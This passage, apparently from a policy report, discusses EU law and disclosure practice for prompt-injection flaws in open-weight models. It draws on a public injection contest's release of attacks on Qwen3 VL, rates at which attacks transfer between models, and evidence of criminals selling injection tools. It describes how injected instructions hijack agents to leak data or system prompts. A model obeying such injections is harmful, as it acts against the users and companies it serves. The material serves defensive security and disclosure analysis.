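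An attack that works on the bare model with the developer's own template and simulated tools doesn't depend on the integrator's code, so it is hard to justify calling it purely an integration flaw, particularly if the developer promotes the model for use in agents. An attack that works only in the product is probably the integrator's problem alone. Trying the attack on both the bare model and the product would therefore help an integrator decide what the law requires, as well as helping a finder decide whom to tell, though the Commission hasn't prescribed such a test for models.

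The draft also encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to pass on what they learn when integration reveals behaviour that wasn't apparent in the component alone. This covers many doubtful cases.

The Act also requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. This requirement applies on the basis of a risk assessment, and a vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. The requirement therefore doesn't necessarily ban all agents, even if every model sometimes obeys injected instructions. A model that obeys them in a laboratory test may be unable to do much harm in a product that can't send messages. An integrator that restricts its agent's tools and records its own reasoning is in a better legal position than one that relies on the model to refuse.

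A CVE for a model would have legal consequences under the European Commission's draft, which treats an exploitable vulnerability as known once it appears in a prominent public database such as the CVE list. The manufacturer would then have to investigate whether the flaw affected its product. A manufacturer can also learn of a flaw from a researcher's report, the press or its own tests, so the absence of a CVE does not excuse ignoring an injection that someone has demonstrated.

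The register also matters when an integrator chooses a model. The European Union suggests several ways to check a component, including searching vulnerability databases, reviewing its security update history and running additional tests. An open model will usually pass the database search because the databases list flaws in applications. Its update history is not very informative either, since a published set of weights never changes. Of these checks, only testing the model against injections is likely to reveal much.

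### Does a derivative count as an independent fork?

A fork is a copy of software that someone develops separately from the original. The European Commission's draft exempted manufacturers from reporting upstream if they had forked an open-source component and no longer relied on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes. The exemption didn't cover copies that manufacturers regularly synchronised with the original.

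The final guidance still emphasizes reliance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer has no duty to report a flaw upstream if it no longer relies on the maintainer for new versions or fixes, if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the flaw. When the duty applies, the manufacturer should use the maintainer's established reporting channel.

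Training a derivative therefore doesn't by itself exempt an integrator from the duty. An integrator that fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 and plans to do the same with the next Kimi release still relies on Moonshot for new versions. An integrator that keeps developing its own line from K2.5 and doesn't intend to return to Moonshot's releases has a much better claim to the exemption. Both examples take a general rule written for code and apply it to models.

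The rule is awkward to apply to model weights because developers don't patch them. An integrator could argue that it never relied on the developer for security fixes, or that nobody maintains a model once its successor appears. If authorities accepted either argument, most integrators could avoid reporting. Article 13(6) gives a reason to reject both, since the duty covers reports to a component's manufacturer as well as its maintainer. The developer also still makes new models, and may carry the flaw into the next one unless somebody reports it.

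A manufacturer that develops a software modification to fix a component must share it with the component's maker or maintainer. An integrator could share a small add-on, such as Shilov and colleagues' attention gates, but whether the Act requires this again depends on whether changes to a model count as software. A limit on whom the assistant may email is easier to classify because it changes the product, not the model.

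A product's maker must assess it again after a "substantial modification", and CMS considers fine-tuning a strong indicator of one. The European Union's own test is whether the change alters the product's intended purpose or increases its risk in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee. Fine-tuning that made an assistant much easier to hijack would meet this test, but training that only made the model more resistant usually wouldn't. Giving an existing assistant a new tool for sending email might well qualify, even though the weights stayed the same.

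An integrator that builds a new product doesn't need to settle this first. The final guidance treats a company that assembles components and sells the result under its own name as the manufacturer of the whole product, including any parts it bought or adapted.

### What do developers outside the EU owe?

The Act applies to products on the EU market wherever their makers are based, so an American integrator that sells a covered assistant in Europe has the same duties as a French one. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a manufacturer based outside the EU also needs an importer, an authorised representative or a similar company in the EU to deal with the authorities.

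For developers of open models, it matters more whether they supply the model commercially, because the European Union exempts open-source components from the manufacturer's duties unless the original maker monetises them. Charging for support at a profit can count as monetisation, and so can requiring users to provide personal data. Merely hosting files on an open repository doesn't put them on the market. A university that publishes weights for free would almost certainly be exempt.

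Companies such as DeepSeek, which gives away R1's weights but also runs its own service, are harder to classify. One could argue that the free release promotes the service and is therefore commercial, or that the weights and the service are separate offerings. A developer that charges an integrator to license a model is more clearly monetising it.

The exemption also requires the source code to be openly shared, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the software. It is unclear what counts as a model's source code, because developers can publish weights without the data and programs that produced them. A licence that restricts who may use the model would make the exemption harder to claim.

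Some organisations that support open-source projects without monetising them have lighter duties under the Act as "open-source software stewards". Stewards include companies that develop and publish open-source software in a business context, so a model developer might be a steward rather than fully exempt.

Garberding ends her presentation by asking whether the model provider, the company that fine-tunes the model or the company that deploys it should be responsible. Under the Act's current text, the integrator that sells the finished product bears most of the responsibility. From December 2027, a European integrator may have to report a flaw to a developer in China or the United States that has no duty under the Act to respond.

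## How much should be published while products remain exposed?

When someone finds a flaw in an open model, the integrators that have built on it need a warning. Nobody has a full list of these integrators, so often only a public warning will reach them all, but attackers can read it too. A published attack on ordinary software becomes less useful as customers install the update, but an attack on open weights keeps working on every product that still runs them, unless the integrator or host has added its own protection.

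The organisers of the public injection contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, faced this problem with 8,648 successful attacks at once.

### What the Arena's organisers released

Dziemian and colleagues published the contest's test environment without the attack texts, so other researchers can try their own attacks in it. They also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but on no closed model. Labs that took part receive the attacks on their own models and on open models. The British and US government institutes receive all the data. Anyone else can ask the organisers for an evaluation on the full set of 2,679 attacks used in the reruns.

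In his post for Gray Swan, Dziemian calls the 95 attacks "safe to publish without compromising proprietary systems". He accounts for companies that rely on closed models, but not for those that built products on open ones. Under this policy, an attack that works on Qwen3 VL can be published only if it fails on closed models. His second reason for withholding the rest of the attacks is to keep the benchmark useful for later evaluations. A developer could otherwise train its model on the attacks meant to test it.

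Neither the study nor the post says whether the organisers warned Alibaba, or any company with a product built on Qwen3 VL, before publishing, though they may have done so privately. Staff from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-wrote the study, but nobody from Alibaba did, and it is unclear whether Alibaba is one of the labs that receive data. CAISI writes that it will use its share of the data to improve its own security tests, but doesn't mention any warnings either.

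Gray Swan asks people who find flaws in its own website and products to allow a reasonable time for a response before they publish. With similar notice, Alibaba could have warned its customers, and hosts could have added filters.

### Which attacks work on which models

The organisers' reruns partly test the claim that the release was safe. The table shows how often attacks that succeeded against one model also worked on others.

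| Model that the attacks first beat | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough against a weak model.

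There is good reason to keep the 44 Opus attacks private. Between 19 and 36 of them would work on each of the other models in the test, including the open ones, so withholding them protects products built on Qwen3 VL as well as Anthropic.

The results for the 276 Qwen attacks also support the claim that the strongest closed models were in little danger. The evidence about the 95 published attacks is less firm than it sounds, because the organisers ran each attack only once on each model in the reruns, which included ten closed models. An attack that worked 5% of the time on each closed model would still have about a 60% chance of failing all ten runs and qualifying for release.

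The claim of safety is wrong for products built on open models. All 95 attacks had succeeded against Qwen3 VL at least once, so they threaten any product that runs those weights without further protection. Their effect on other open models is unknown. The range of 25% to 64% covers all 276 Qwen attacks and may include some closed models, such as Amazon's. The 95 are probably weaker than average, since the organisers selected them for failing elsewhere. But even if only 10% worked on Kimi K2, an attacker would still have nine or ten usable texts.

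### The organisers' best defence

The organisers can reply that the 95 attacks add little to what attackers could already do. In the reruns, 53% of all the attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL, so no integrator could safely have relied on it to resist injections. The contestants also wrote each attack for a particular scenario. An attacker would have to adapt it to a real product, and someone able to do that could probably write a working injection from scratch.

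Publication also helps defenders, because an integrator can run the published attacks against its own product, including its filters and limits on tools, without hiring anyone to write new ones. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the email contest similarly aimed to improve defences and make the techniques more widely known.

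How much defenders gain from a collection of attacks depends more on its variety than its size. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of the small open model Qwen3-4B on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. They then tried three new attacks on 40 difficult cases. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 cases and the other copy in 11. The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few tricks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups.

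The experiment also shows that a developer can generate thousands of attacks without any public release. Small integrators are more likely to need published attacks, though mainly for testing, since few of them train models to resist injection.

### Do attackers use published attacks?

Publishing research would do little harm if attackers ignored it. In April 2026, Google reported the results of searching an archive of the public web for injections. Most of those it found were pranks, experiments or attempts to promote a business. Few were advanced attacks like the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025, and Google concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

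That evidence is encouraging but limited. The archive leaves out most social media, and a web scan can't cover emails, which are the more likely route for an attack on a company's assistant. Google also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and expects attacks to become more sophisticated.

More recent reports support this. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that the security company Proofpoint found criminals developing and selling tools for indirect injection. Cybersecurity Dive gives the price as $150 a month. Neither report shows that these tools contain published attacks or work well against current models. But sellers could easily collect published attacks that have already worked against a popular open model, and buyers wouldn't need the skill to write their own.

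People copy simple injections. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found about 15,300 on the web, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The search probably exaggerated this concentration, because it looked for phrases mostly from earlier publications and would have missed unfamiliar wordings. Only 13 of the injections asked for secrets or a system prompt. When the researchers tried injections from the web on 13 models, the models complied at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the page kept its original structure.

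The Qwen attacks are weak, which makes releasing them less dangerous but not safe. Even a weak attack can benefit an attacker if it takes no effort to copy and reaches enough assistants.

### How long finders wait

An embargo is the time a finder waits before publishing. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a report almost every day on injection flaws in products such as ChatGPT, Cursor and Devin. Willison (2025) recounts in *The Summer of Johann* that many of the vendors had not fixed the flaws after 90 or 120 days. Rehberger said he published so that users could protect themselves and make informed decisions about the risk.

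Willison thinks that fixing most of the unfixed flaws would have made the products much less useful. Waiting longer to publish would probably not have produced fixes for those flaws, and users would have remained unaware of the danger. Rehberger's reports also named the affected products. A report that names only an open model is less useful to users, who often don't know which model a product runs.

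Open-source software has much shorter embargoes. Companies and projects that distribute operating systems, such as Debian and Red Hat, share unpublished flaws on two private mailing lists. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days and recommends less than seven. According to Openwall, embargoes for 44 reports in the first seven months of 2025 averaged just over seven days, and the longest lasted about 20.

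Solar Designer (2023), one of the people who run these lists, concedes in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* that 14 days may not be enough for processor design flaws, which affect many companies and are hard to repair. Flaws in trained weights are similar in both respects.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026), a participant in a related public list observes that 14 days is far shorter than the time it takes to train a large model. He was discussing whether a chatbot could learn a secret flaw from its users' messages and reveal it before the embargo ended. The comparison also matters for how long developers need to fix a model, since Garberding estimates that full retraining can take months.

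A two-week embargo would give known hosts and integrators time to add filters or restrict an agent's tools, but would rarely be long enough for the developer to release a new model. Waiting months for that release would leave unknown integrators without a warning in the meantime. It makes more sense to base the embargo on how quickly hosts and integrators can protect their products. The developer can use the same time to prepare a warning and start work on the next release.

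### What to publish and what to hold back

Publishing only attack success rates gives attackers almost nothing beyond a ranking of the easiest targets. CAISI argues that these comparisons help users understand the risks of models they might adopt. However, an integrator that has already built on Qwen3 VL can learn from a 53% success rate that it has a problem, but not what to change.

A general description of the attack is more useful, and it still gives attackers much less than the text would. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attempts into 27 strategies and published a success rate for each, along with simplified examples. The rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%, compared with 3.2% for all attempts, so the most successful strategy would have improved an average contestant's chances by only about a third. A text that already works helps much more. In the reruns, texts that had already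 beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded about 100 times as often as an ordinary attempt on it had in the contest, though the comparison is rough because contestants' skills varied.

Integrators can often act on a description alone. Another company could copy Mistral's fix for LeChat, for example, without seeing the text that caused the leak. People who measure a model's resistance, build filters or train the next release need the attack text most.

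The private mailing lists offer a model for sharing attack texts with these people. Openwall tells finders to send only information that members can act on during the embargo. Members may use it only to fix the flaw for their own users, with rare exceptions for protecting their most essential infrastructure. Applicants must have a record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. By that standard, Alibaba and the hosts that serve Qwen3 VL should be among the first to receive attacks on it. A rival lab can use those attacks to train its own model, but it can't protect Alibaba's users.

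Vetting would also exclude some companies that use open models. Openwall's lists don't admit an organisation whose only users are its own staff, so a similar rule would exclude a company that builds an assistant for internal use. Small integrators might not have the required record of fixes. Dahlman warns that any recipient might leak what they receive, so admitting everyone who runs an open model would defeat the purpose of vetting. Hosts could test the attacks for customers who are left out, but excluded companies that run the weights themselves would depend on the public description.

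When an embargo ends, Openwall requires the finder to publish enough detail for people outside the lists to fix the flaw, but allows the finder to withhold the attack that exploits it for up to 30 days. The delay can reflect how long other people would need to develop the attack independently. This partly supports the Arena organisers. Withholding a working injection gains little time on a weak model, where an attacker can soon find another, but gains more on Opus 4.5, where contestants needed about 200 attempts for each success.

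Openwall's 30-day limit suits software that people can update. An attack on an open-weight model can remain dangerous long after 30 days, so a strong attack should stay private while many products still run the vulnerable model. Publishing the full text of an attack is easier to justify when almost anyone could write it, or when the responsible company denies the flaw and people need proof. Even when the company denies the flaw, a recording of the attack and a log of the tool calls may be convincing enough.

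The organisers plan to repeat the contest, so they will probably face the same decision again. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 challenge. Before publishing attacks on an open model, the organisers could run each one several times on the other open models and withhold any that work widely. They could also give the developers and main hosts two weeks' notice, and say so in the release.
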